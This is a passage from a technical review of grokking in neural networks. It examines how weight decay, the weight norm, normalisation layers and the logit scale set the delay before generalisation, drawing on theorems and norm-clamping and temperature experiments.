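steps. According to the paper, the grokking delay equals this number up to a constant factor.

The derivation assumes that the loss gradient is zero wherever the network fits its training data, so only decay and random noise move the weights. Cross-entropy never meets this condition exactly. The derivation also assumes that test loss stays high while the squared norm is clearly above V_post. Much of the argument depends on this second assumption, which presupposes the link between norm and generalisation that needs explaining.

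The experiments used one-layer transformers and AdamW. Ten runs on addition modulo 97 used half of the pairs for training, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The squared norm fell from about 3,900 in most of these runs to about 300, and the delay averaged 1,000 steps, compared with a predicted 1,251. Across 293 runs on three kinds of task, the delay was close to inversely proportional to the weight decay and to the learning rate, and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. In the third task, sparse parity, the model must determine whether a few chosen bits of a longer string contain an odd number of ones. In all 15 sparse parity runs, the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation, and there was no delay.

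The formula predicts how the delay changes with the training settings better than it predicts how the delay varies between runs with the same settings. Among the ten runs on addition modulo 97, the predicted and measured delays are essentially uncorrelated, although this comparison is coarse because all reported times are multiples of 200 steps.

The norm shrank more slowly than weight decay alone would have made it shrink, which is consistent with the gradient still pushing outward. Decay removes a fraction ηλ = 0.001 of every weight per step, and so about 2ηλ = 0.002 of the squared norm, while the fitted rate was 0.0014. Truong and colleagues compared that rate with ηλ rather than 2ηλ and concluded that AdamW speeds up the contraction.

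Truong and colleagues also argue that, under weight decay, grokking requires V_mem to exceed V_post. This requirement does not hold without weight decay, since the StableMax networks of Prieto and colleagues grokked while their norm rose. The formula is best read as an estimate of how long decay takes to bring the norm down. It does not cover what happens when an experimenter holds the norm fixed, which Truong and colleagues studied in their later clamping experiments.

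### Drift along the zero-loss manifold

For squared error, we can describe the slow phase in more detail without assuming large initial weights or a homogeneous network. A network with more weights than training targets usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data exactly. These settings form the zero-loss manifold, a curved surface in weight space. Because the loss is zero everywhere on this surface, even very weak decay can determine where on it the network ends up.

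Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training has two phases in the limit of vanishing decay:

1. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without decay. That path leads to the manifold.
2. Over times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along the manifold in the direction that lowers their norm fastest.

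If s = λt is time measured in units of 1/λ, the second phase follows

dw/ds = −P(w)w

where P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that is tangent to the manifold at w. Decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin, which usually means partly off the surface. As soon as they leave it, the loss gradient pushes them back. It cancels the perpendicular part of the pull, but has nothing with which to oppose the tangential part.

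In linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the distance from the manifold shrinks at the rate σ² + λ in a direction where the data matrix has singular value σ, while the weights shrink along the manifold at the rate λ. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.001, approaching the manifold takes about one unit of time and shrinking along it takes about 1,000.

The proof requires a smooth loss function and a training path that stays bounded without weight decay. It also requires the relevant stationary points to form a smooth manifold, and the loss to curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction off it. The boundedness condition rules out cross-entropy on data that the network can fit perfectly, because without decay the weights would grow without bound. Boursier and colleagues describe the manifold in that case as lying "at infinity".

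The main experiment recovered a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. The model was a product of two matrices that could represent ranks up to 10. With a weight decay of 0.001, training loss was near zero by time 1, but the reconstruction had ten large singular values. From about time 100, all but three decayed, and by time 10,000 the model had found the true matrix. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons behaved similarly on ten points taken from a sum of three ReLUs. It fitted the points with a complicated curve by about time 1, and the drift had led it to a much simpler curve by time 100,000. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, so the evidence for them is only empirical.

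Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, arrived at a very similar description independently. The paper assumes squared error, a smooth network with at least as many weights as training targets, gradient flow, and a decay that tends to zero. It adds the penalty λ||θ||² instead of half that amount, so the weights shrink twice as fast for the same λ. Three results support the description:

- **Staying near the manifold.** Gradient flow never increases the sum of loss and penalty. A network that starts at zero loss can therefore never reach a loss above λ||θ(0)||², which is tiny when λ is.
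- **No singular points.** For almost every choice of training targets, the zero-loss set has no points where it crosses itself or otherwise fails to be smooth.
- **Perpendicular gradients.** Near the manifold, the cosine between the loss gradient and any tangent direction is at most proportional to the distance from the manifold.

The gradient contributes little to the drift along the manifold. Weight decay keeps the network at a distance of order λ from the manifold, where the gradient also has a length of order λ. Only a fraction of order λ of that gradient points along the manifold, so its tangential component is of order λ². The tangential component of weight decay is of order λ, which is much larger when λ is small.

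The second result is limited because "almost every" can leave out the structured targets that matter. Boursier and colleagues had to exclude singular points in their matrix example, and they note that a low-rank solution, the kind that generalises, may be such a point. Their theorem describes the drift towards that solution but does not prove that the weights reach it.

To test the description, Musat trained five small ReLU networks on addition modulo 11 with squared error and a weight decay of 0.0001. At each step, Musat estimated the direction along the manifold that would lower the norm fastest and compared it with the direction in which the weights actually moved. The two directions matched most closely as the networks were grokking.

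Training accuracy can reach 100% long before the weights are near the manifold, which limits what the theory covers. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. But Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error classifiers grokked without it, while their outputs were still well short of the targets. Those networks could keep learning from the loss itself, so grokking did not require a drift along the manifold.

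### Shrinking without changing the function

Both theorems describe how the weights move, but neither implies that the drift improves test accuracy. Some of that movement has no effect on the network's outputs. The simplest case is a network with two weights that computes f(x) = w₁w₂x. If it is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, the zero-loss manifold is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and every point on it gives the same function, f(x) = x.

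For half the squared error, gradient flow with decay is

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₂ − λw₁

dw₂/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₁ − λw₂

Multiply the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂, then subtract. The terms that come from the loss cancel, leaving

d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = −2λ(w₁² − w₂²)

The imbalance between the two weights therefore decays exactly as e^(−2λt), whatever the loss is doing. On the manifold it also determines the squared norm, which equals the square root of (w₁² − w₂²)² + 4. Starting from (4, 1/4) with λ = 0.001 gives:

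| Time | w₁, w₂ | Imbalance | Squared norm | Output for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 0.25 | 15.94 | 16.06 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 2.46, 0.41 | 5.86 | 6.20 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.60, 0.63 | 2.16 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.08, 0.93 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

The squared norm falls by a factor of eight. Decay pulls the product w₁w₂ below 1, but never below about 0.999, so the function hardly changes. A plot of the norm would look much like one from a grokking run, with a quick fit and then a long decline over a time of order 1/λ. The norm-ratio formula would give a substantial delay for this model, although the model has nothing left to learn.

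In larger bias-free ReLU networks, too, gradient flow without weight decay preserves the difference between two layers' squared norms. With weight decay, the difference shrinks as e^(−2λt), so about 14% of it is left after a time of 1/λ. The same holds for the difference between the squared norms of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The exact law does not hold under Adam.

### A drift that changes the function

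Musat's example with three weights is different. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is supposed to learn to add three numbers, and its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The zero-loss manifold is the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Every point on this plane fits the training example, but different points give different outputs for almost all other inputs. From each of four starting points, the model first moved to the plane and then went straight toward the point on it with the smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), where the model computes ordinary addition.

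Suppose the model starts on the plane at (3, 0, 0), so that it triples the first number and ignores the others. To a close approximation, its weights follow (1, 1, 1) + e^(−λt)(2, −1, −1) when the decay pull is λw, as in the two-weight model. With λ = 0.001, its answer to 1 + 2 + 4 changes as follows:

| Time | Weights | Squared norm | Answer to 1 + 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
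| 1,000 | 1.74, 0.63, 0.63 | 3.81 | 5.53 |
| 3,000 | 1.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.01 | 6.80 |

The squared norm falls by a factor of three, less than in the two-weight model, but this time the model learns the rule. The improvement also depends on the task. If the correct rule had been to triple the first number, the model would have started with perfect test results and the same drift would have ruined them.

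In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) calculate how much higher the test error is in linear regression when the weights have not drifted far enough. They assume more weights than examples and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the weights fit the training data but lie a random displacement away from the smallest-norm solution, the expected test error rises by the squared length of that displacement. Every displacement along the manifold changes the function in this model, so none of the excess norm is harmless, whereas in a deep network some of it is.

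For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the two kinds of excess can be separated with simple algebra. If a hidden neuron has incoming weights of norm a and outgoing weights of norm b, its contribution to the squared norm is

a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab

Rescaling the neuron can bring the first term to zero without affecting any output, but it cannot change the second term because the product ab stays the same. In the two-weight model, the initial squared norm of 16.06 is the sum of a first term of 14.06, which disappears, and a second term of 2, which does not. We can't infer anything about generalisation from a fall in the first term. When the second term falls, the neurons' contributions have changed, which usually changes the function, although changes in different neurons can cancel. Both terms can fall over times of order 1/λ, so if the total norm declines during grokking, we can't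 tell from the total alone which term is responsible.

Musat also simulated the drift on its own by updating only the first layer of a two-layer network for addition modulo 37. Recalculating the best second layer at every step kept the training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, which corresponds to a time of 1/λ in Musat's convention. The embeddings formed circles, as they do in networks that grok in ordinary training. With squared error, then, moving along the zero-loss manifold is enough to produce both the delay and the rule.

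If the drift sets the length of the delay, speeding it up should make networks generalise sooner. Muscarnera and colleagues trained networks without decay until they fitted the data, then switched on decay together with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They set the momentum coefficient to 1 − 2√(λη), the value at which the weights approach their target fastest without oscillating. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, this cuts the slow phase from about 1/(λη) steps to about 1/√(λη). For λη = 10⁻⁶, that means thousands of steps instead of millions. On modular addition, their method converged faster than standard optimisers. But momentum speeds up all slow movement, including the harmless rebalancing of layers, so the experiment cannot show which part of the drift matters for generalisation.

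Weight changes that leave every prediction unchanged can still help indirectly. Rebalancing two layers changes how fast each learns, as in Wang's single-neuron model. Under cross-entropy, shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous network reduces its margins, which restores the gradient that changes the weights' direction. In both cases, decay only creates better conditions for learning, and later updates that change the function must produce the rise in test accuracy.

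## Weights whose size the output ignores

Weights that feed a normalisation layer are scale-invariant, so shrinking them doesn't change the network's function or reduce its margins. It does affect learning, because the norm of these weights determines how fast their direction changes.

### Why larger weights turn more slowly

Let w be a group of scale-invariant weights and ℒ(w) the training loss, with all other weights held fixed. Then

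ℒ(cw) = ℒ(w) for every c > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

⟨∇ℒ(w), w⟩ = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives c∇ℒ(cw) = ∇ℒ(w), or

∇ℒ(cw) = ∇ℒ(w)/c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, state both facts as lemmas and trace the second to the inventors of batch normalisation.

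Write G for the length of the gradient when the weights have norm one. At norm ||w||, a step of gradient descent has length ηG/||w||. Dividing by the norm gives the angle through which the step turns the weights, about ηG/||w||² radians. Doubling the norm quarters this angle, because the step is half as long and the vector it turns is twice as long. With η = 0.1 and G = 1:

| Norm | Gradient | Step length | Turn per step (radians) |
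|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) calls η/||w||² the effective learning rate, meaning the learning rate that would turn weights of norm one equally fast. Doubling the weights divides it by four. This slowdown is mild compared with that of the homogeneous example network under cross-entropy, where doubling the weights made them turn about 9,000 times more slowly.

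### Growth without an outward pull

Since the gradient has no radial part, scale-invariant weights grow only because training takes finite steps. By Pythagoras' theorem,

||w_new||² = ||w||² + η²G²/||w||²

The growth slows as the weights get longer. If G stays constant, the norm eventually grows like the fourth root of the number of steps, so each doubling takes 16 times as long as the one before. With the values in the table, the norm takes about 750 steps to grow from 1 to 2 and about 12,000 to grow from 2 to 4.

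This growth corrects a learning rate that is too high, because large steps lengthen the weights until each step turns them by a small enough angle. Arora and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient whatever fixed learning rate the scale-invariant weights use, as long as the other weights use a suitable one. Their proof assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

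### The equilibrium norm

Weight decay works against the growth. If each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, then

||w_new||² = (1 − ηλ)²||w||² + η²G²/||w||²

The norm stops changing when the two sides are equal. Ignoring the tiny term in η²λ², this happens at

||w||⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

The equilibrium norm is thus proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, as van Laarhoven found. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and G = 1, it is about 2.7. Putting this norm into the formula for the turn per step gives

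ηG/||w||² = √(2ηλ)

or 0.014 radians in the example. G has dropped out. If the gradient weakens, decay shortens the weights until they turn as fast as before, although this adjustment takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, named the balanced state and analysed it for several optimisers. (Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as √(η/λ), but its own formulas imply √(ηλ).)

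Weight decay on scale-invariant weights therefore controls the effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven tested this on a small batch-normalised image classifier and found that test error was roughly constant across settings with the same predicted effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to norm one after every update, the decay strength hardly mattered unless it was very large.

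Li and Arora (2019) proved in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that an exponentially increasing learning rate can exactly replace weight decay. Without momentum, training without decay but multiplying the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)⁻² at each step produces the same sequence of functions as training with decay. For ηλ = 0.001, the learning rate doubles about every 350 steps. For one standard image network, the equivalent schedule raised the learning rate by about 48% per epoch. The weights grew exponentially, but normalisation kept the network's behaviour stable.

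### Adam and Muon

Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/||w||. Its effective learning rate is η/||w||, so doubling the norm only halves the turn. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, goes further by setting all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to one. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, showed that this also makes the step length independent of the norm, so without decay the weights grow much faster than under gradient descent:

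| Optimiser | Turn per step | Norm after t steps without decay | Equilibrium norm with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ∝ η/‖w‖² | ∝ t^(1/4) | ∝ (η/λ)^(1/4) |
| AdamW | ∝ η/‖w‖ | ∝ t^(1/2) | ∝ (η/λ)^(1/2) |
| Muon | ∝ η/‖w‖ | ∝ t^(1/2) | ∝ (η/λ)^(1/2) |

For AdamW, Kosson and colleagues predict that weights at equilibrium turn by √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step, where β₁ is the share of the old gradient average that Adam keeps at each step. With β₁ = 0.9, a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1, as in many grokking experiments, this is about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. The angle is the same for every layer. If the decay is instead added to the loss as a penalty, the angle depends on the size of the gradient, and some layers turn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues think this partly explains why AdamW works better.

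These predictions are only a rough guide to grokking. They treat successive gradients as random noise, which suits training on small batches. But most grokking experiments use the whole training set at every step, so successive gradients can point the same way for a long time. Adam's steps also need not be exactly perpendicular to the weights, because Adam scales each weight's update separately. For Muon, Li measured the cosine between the weights and the step in a small language model. The averages over 24 weight matrices were within about 0.002 of zero, though positive and negative values could have cancelled out.

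### What this changes for grokking

Enlarging scale-invariant weights is not an NLM direction, so their norm can affect the grokking delay only through the speed of learning.

Li and Arora showed that, under gradient descent, multiplying scale-invariant weights by c does not change the sequence of functions the network computes during training if the learning rate is multiplied by c² and the weight decay is divided by c². A testable consequence is that doubling the norm should leave the grokking delay unchanged when the learning rate is four times as high and the weight decay a quarter as strong. In a homogeneous network trained on cross-entropy, adjusting the learning rate and weight decay cannot fully compensate, because the larger weights also change the logits.

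For these weights, drift along the zero-loss manifold also no longer explains generalisation. If weights w fit the data exactly, so do all their positive multiples. The manifold therefore contains the whole line from w towards the origin, and decay pulls the weights along that line without changing the function, so it cannot favour a simpler solution in this way. Decay also keeps raising the effective learning rate, until the steps become too large for the network to stay at its solution. Li and Arora give a toy example in which gradient descent reaches zero training error with either normalisation or weight decay, but not with both. Decay could thus push a network out of a memorised solution, but this argument does not show that the network will find a better one.

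A large initial norm can still cause a long delay. Under gradient descent, weights that start ten times too large change direction 100 times too slowly. Weight decay needs about (ln 10)/(ηλ) steps to shrink them tenfold, or 2,300 steps for ηλ = 0.001. Lyu and colleagues' theorem for homogeneous networks gives a delay of the same form, although in those networks the norm amplifies the outputs. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore doesn't help distinguish between the two mechanisms.

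### Raising the effective learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that the effective learning rate, rather than the weight norm itself, causes grokking. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 117, using Adam for a million steps on 20% of the pairs. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, both with the norm left free and with the weights periodically rescaled to their original norm. Nearly all the networks fitted the training set, typically within 1,000 steps.

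Networks whose weights were rescaled to hold their norm fixed generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds. Networks whose norm could change needed strong weight decay to do as well, and their results depended more on the learning rate than on the decay. So a network can grok without its norm falling below the initial value. But these transformers had no normalisation layers, so fixing the norm also limited the size of the logits, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

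When Lyle and colleagues added normalisation layers, the rescaled networks failed to generalise at all. The researchers attribute this to the normalisation making the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which concentrated attention on fewer positions. An unconstrained network could compensate by shrinking its query and key matrices, but the rescaling prevented this. Applying weight decay to the learned gains of the normalisation layers restored grokking.

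The most direct evidence comes from this last setup, which combines normalisation, rescaled weights and decaying gains. Lyle and colleagues first trained the networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. They raised it to 0.01, then gradually lowered it again. The networks soon generalised, and more of their hidden neurons switched on or off for given inputs. Raising the learning rate only to 0.001 produced neither effect. Since the rescaling held the weight norm roughly constant, the experiment shows that faster turning can end the delay without a fall in the norm. It doesn't show that slow turning causes the delay in ordinary runs, where the logits can also grow.

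### What normalisation leaves free in a transformer

In many transformers, the last normalisation layer comes just before the unembedding matrix. If ĥ is the normalised hidden state, g the learned gain and w_k the unembedding row for class k, the logit is

z_k = ⟨w_k, g ⊙ ĥ⟩

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the layer has no bias. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that one can fold the gain into the unembedding without changing any logit. Doubling either the gain or the unembedding doubles every logit, and doubling both quadruples them. In a network that has fitted its training set, enlarging this gain is therefore an NLM direction, just like enlarging the unembedding.

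The final normalisation prevents the logits from growing through longer hidden states. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that the gradient with respect to the last hidden state has no radial part if a normalisation layer follows. Without that layer, cross-entropy pushes the hidden state outward once the correct class has a positive margin. The layer limits the length of ĥ to √d, where d is the number of entries, so no logit can exceed √d times the length of g ⊙ w_k. The network can then raise its logits only by turning ĥ towards the right rows or by enlarging the gain and the unembedding.

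Weight decay may limit the unembedding but not the gain, because it is usually applied to weight matrices and not to other parameters, as Kosson and colleagues note. A growing gain can then offset a shrinking unembedding. Kim and colleagues' transformer normalises the hidden state after every addition to it, but still applies a learned gain to the logits.

Logit growth also slows the training of scale-invariant weights in earlier layers, because larger margins shrink G, the part of these weights' gradient that does not depend on their own norm. Under gradient descent, the weights can therefore stall even if their norm stays constant, though Adam delays this. A normalised transformer can still have the vanishing gradients described earlier, but the total weight norm is a poor measure of their severity.

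### The norm at the moment of grokking

Truong and colleagues, in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, examined how well different norms predict grokking in a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the usual name for layer normalisation. They compared runs with different amounts of training data, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Norm at grokking | Coefficient of variation |
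|---|---|
| All weights | 0.15–0.17 |
| Unembedding only | 0.03–0.05 |

The unembedding norm also varied by only about 4% when the learning rate changed tenfold, though it did depend on weight decay and task size. Truong and colleagues conclude that the relevant norm in a normalised network is that of the weights after the last normalisation, since these set the scale of the logits. In their view, the sizes of the earlier weights can drift freely because they have no effect on the function.

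The drift is real, but those earlier norms still affect how fast the weights change direction, and the query and key matrices affect how sharply attention focuses. A nearly constant unembedding norm also doesn't show that this norm triggers grokking. Cross-entropy pushes the unembedding norm up and weight decay pulls it down, so it may settle near the same value in every run well before the network generalises.

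An intervention supports this caution. When Truong and colleagues held the unembedding's norm above the value it usually has at grokking, the delay at most doubled, and doing the same to a group of earlier weights had a comparable effect. Without LayerNorm, holding the total norm at different values changed the grokking time by more than a factor of 100 (see the next section). LayerNorm clearly weakens the link between norm and delay, but Truong and colleagues did not rule out that several norms together control the timing. A learned gain, if the model had one, could also have compensated for the fixed unembedding norm.

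### Where the normalisation layer sits

Networks with and without LayerNorm differ in more than scale invariance. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto tested several LayerNorm placements in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Networks with LayerNorm only on the input to the feed-forward block generalised fastest. Networks with LayerNorm on the inputs to both blocks came next, then those with it only on the attention input, which were only slightly faster than networks without LayerNorm. RMS normalisation gave very similar results. None of these networks normalised the input to the unembedding, so a limit on hidden-state length at the output cannot explain the differences.

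Singh and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward block memorises by using the length of its input, a shortcut that normalisation removes. To test this, they recalculated the training loss of a network without LayerNorm after rescaling each of the block's inputs to length one. The loss rose sharply while the network was memorising, and the effect weakened as it grokked. This shows that the network relied on scale, but not necessarily for memorisation. In a ReLU block without biases, dividing the input by its length divides the output by the same amount, so some of the higher loss may simply reflect a smaller contribution from the block.

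Networks with LayerNorm only on the inputs to the queries and keys did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. Their attention was more concentrated, as in the failed runs of Lyle and colleagues, and concentrated attention makes it harder to combine information from both numbers. Normalising only the inputs to the values, the vectors that attention averages, sped up grokking considerably.

Even effects specific to LayerNorm need not come from scale invariance. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that a transformer with LayerNorm compresses its representations well after grokking, while the baseline transformer does so mostly before. If scale invariance caused the difference, RMS normalisation should also delay compression. But in a test with thresholds fixed in advance, the share of compression that came before grokking was 0.90 with RMS normalisation and 0.88 in the baseline, and the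 explanation was rejected. To isolate the role of scale, experiments have to control it directly, by holding the weight norm or the logits fixed or, as in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), by confining the residual stream to a sphere.

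## Is it the norm or the logits that sets the delay?

In ordinary training, the weight norm, the logits and the test accuracy all change together, so observation alone cannot show whether the norm or the logits set the grokking delay. Two papers published by the same group in June 2026 controlled the norm and the logits. Truong and colleagues held the weight norm at chosen values and found that networks with larger norms grokked much later. Truong then kept the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant, which removed most of the extra delay. A larger norm therefore seems to delay grokking mainly by enlarging the logits, at least in small networks trained with cross-entropy on modular addition. Other experiments show that a network can generalise while its norm rises and fail to generalise while its norm falls.

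### The norm at which networks grok

Truong and colleagues trained a small network with three weight matrices: an embedding for the input numbers, a hidden layer with GELU activations, and an output layer. They called the weight norm at the moment of grokking the "critical norm". For addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, it was 56.4 when they trained on 30% of the pairs and 55.7 when they trained on 65%. For a given task size, the critical norm varied by 1–2% across training fractions. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the critical norm by less than 1% but the grokking time sevenfold.

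The critical norm did depend on other settings. It rose from 49 to 55 to 63 as the weight decay fell from 3 to 1 to 0.3, and from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97.

Such a stable value might be a threshold the norm has to cross before the network can generalise, or just the value the norm usually has by the time the network generalises for some other reason. The norm peaked at around step 340, after the network had memorised the training set, and then declined under weight decay until the network grokked. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found the same pattern in all 14 runs that had a clear delay. The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. That fits a causal role for the norm, but strong weight decay could also speed up both the fall and the generalisation.

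### Holding the norm fixed

To test for a threshold, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm. From a fixed step after memorisation, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every update, so that the norm stayed at ρ times its critical value. Runs with different ρ had the same initial weights, the same training data and the same history up to that step. If the critical norm were a threshold, networks held above it would never generalise. In fact they did, but much later. These are the median times for p = 59 at a learning rate of 0.001:

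| ρ | Norm | Grokking time (steps) | Relative to ρ = 1 | e^(7.5(ρ − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

The last column gives the delay law that Truong and colleagues fitted to four moduli between 41 and 71, in which grokking time is proportional to e^(7.5ρ). Raising the norm by 1% increases the grokking time by about 8%, and a 9% rise doubles it. At ρ = 1.15 the law predicts 3.1 times the baseline, and the follow-up measured 3.4 times at both p = 59 and p = 97.

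The law is a good approximation over a limited range. The time grows by factors of 2.7, 3.3 and 2.1 from one row of the table to the next, whereas an exact exponential would give the same factor each time. The exponent may also depend on the size of the task, since the slopes with respect to ρ in Truong's follow-up are about 7.6 for p = 59 and 6.2 for p = 97. For p = 31, a network held at ρ = 0.85 did not grok in the time allowed, so a norm can also be too small.

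A one-layer transformer without normalisation was about twice as sensitive, with an exponent of about 15. Its grokking time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 99,920 at ρ = 1.20. If Truong and colleagues had stopped training at 30,000 steps, they would have concluded that the higher norms prevented grokking.

These networks generalised at a constant norm, so the norm does not have to fall during the delay. Weight decay also had almost no effect while the clamp was on, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same proportion and the clamp immediately restores their size. The earlier norm-ratio formula of Truong and colleagues gives no delay when the norms at memorisation and after grokking are equal, so it cannot apply to clamped networks.

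### What the clamp rules out

The repeated rescaling might itself have disturbed training. Truong tested this by training networks freely for 800 steps, past memorisation, and then continuing from the same state in four ways. N₀ is the norm at step 800, and the table gives the median number of further steps until grokking:

| After step 800 | p = 59 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm held at N₀/1.15 | 1,525 | 1,338 |
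| Norm left free | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at N₀ | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held at 1.15 × N₀ | 24,162 | 21,600 |

Networks in the last two rows underwent the same operation at every step, but those with the larger norm took more than three times as long to grok, so the value of the norm affects the delay as well as the rescaling. The free networks grokked sooner than those held at N₀ because weight decay could still shrink their weights.

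A lower effective learning rate cannot explain most of the effect either, although *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes it as the cause of grokking delays. Under Adam, raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 reduced the effective learning rate by only about a third but lengthened the grokking time 19-fold. Multiplying the learning rate by eight shortened the grokking time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

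Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, changed the grokking time by a factor of only 1.2 between ρ = 0.70 and ρ = 1.30, because training soon restored the usual norm. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also reports a modest effect, in networks that combined the weight direction of one run with the norm of another. On modular addition, their delays moved on average 28% of the way towards the delay of the run that supplied the norm, and on multiplication they moved 41%. Swapping the norm of only one group of layers had no detectable effect.

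Truong and colleagues also argue that the clamp holds networks in slow, high-norm states that no weight decay can produce, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. They compared the clamped runs with free runs at weight decays of 1 to 8, but elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, the same norm as at ρ = 1.15. On sparse parity, they found that holding the norm high did no more than weaker weight decay.

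### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The clamp changes the logits along with the norm. The network has three weight matrices, so if we ignore its biases and the curvature of GELU, it is homogeneous of degree 3. Making the weights 15% larger then multiplies the logits by 1.15³, or about 1.52. Under cross-entropy, larger logits shrink the gradient, which could cause the delay regardless of the weight norm.

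To separate the effect of the norm from that of the logits, Truong divided the logits by a constant temperature τ before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the logits used in the loss without changing the norm. Unlike the networks of Prieto and colleagues, a clamped network cannot cancel the temperature by enlarging all its weights.

The table shows medians over 12 runs for p = 59. The effective logit scale is the length of the logit vector after division by τ, averaged over all input pairs at the grokking step.

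| ρ | τ | Memorisation time | Grokking time | Effective logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 175 | 3,675 | 23.9 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 175 | 12,600 | 34.3 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 175 | 6,825 | 26.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 175 | 4,700 | 23.1 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 200 | 3,450 | 20.9 |

Raising the norm lengthened the grokking time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. A temperature of 1.7 then brought it down to 3,450, slightly below the baseline, although the norm was still 15% higher.

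The time to memorise hardly changed, so the temperature did not simply speed up all of training. This check is informative because the temperature applied from the first step. The clamp began at step 500, after the networks had memorised the training set, so it could not have affected memorisation. (Truong describes the clamp as starting before memorisation, but the reported times show otherwise.)

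Truong quantified the role of the logits by estimating the grokking time at the raised norm when the effective logit scale equals its baseline value of 23.9. Interpolating between the rows for τ = 1.3 and τ = 1.5 gives about 5,170 steps. Matching the logits removed about 7,430 of the 8,925 extra steps, a recovery fraction of 0.83. For p = 97, the fraction was 0.89.

### Is the logit scale a cause or an outcome?

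Truong's recovery fractions depend on logits measured at the moment of grokking. Even at a fixed norm, the logits keep changing as the weight vector turns, so their size at that moment depends partly on what the network has learned and how long it has trained.

Homogeneity offers a way around this problem, because it predicts the right temperature in advance. In an exactly homogeneous network of degree 3,

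f(ρθ; x)/ρ³ = f(θ; x)

so a temperature of ρ³ would cancel the effect of a larger norm on the loss, for every direction of the weights. Only the effective learning rate would still differ. For ρ = 1.15, the required temperature is 1.52. At the nearest value that Truong tested, 1.5, the grokking time was 4,700 steps for p = 59 and 2,188 for p = 97. This corresponds to recovery fractions of 0.89 and 0.90, without using the measured logits at all.

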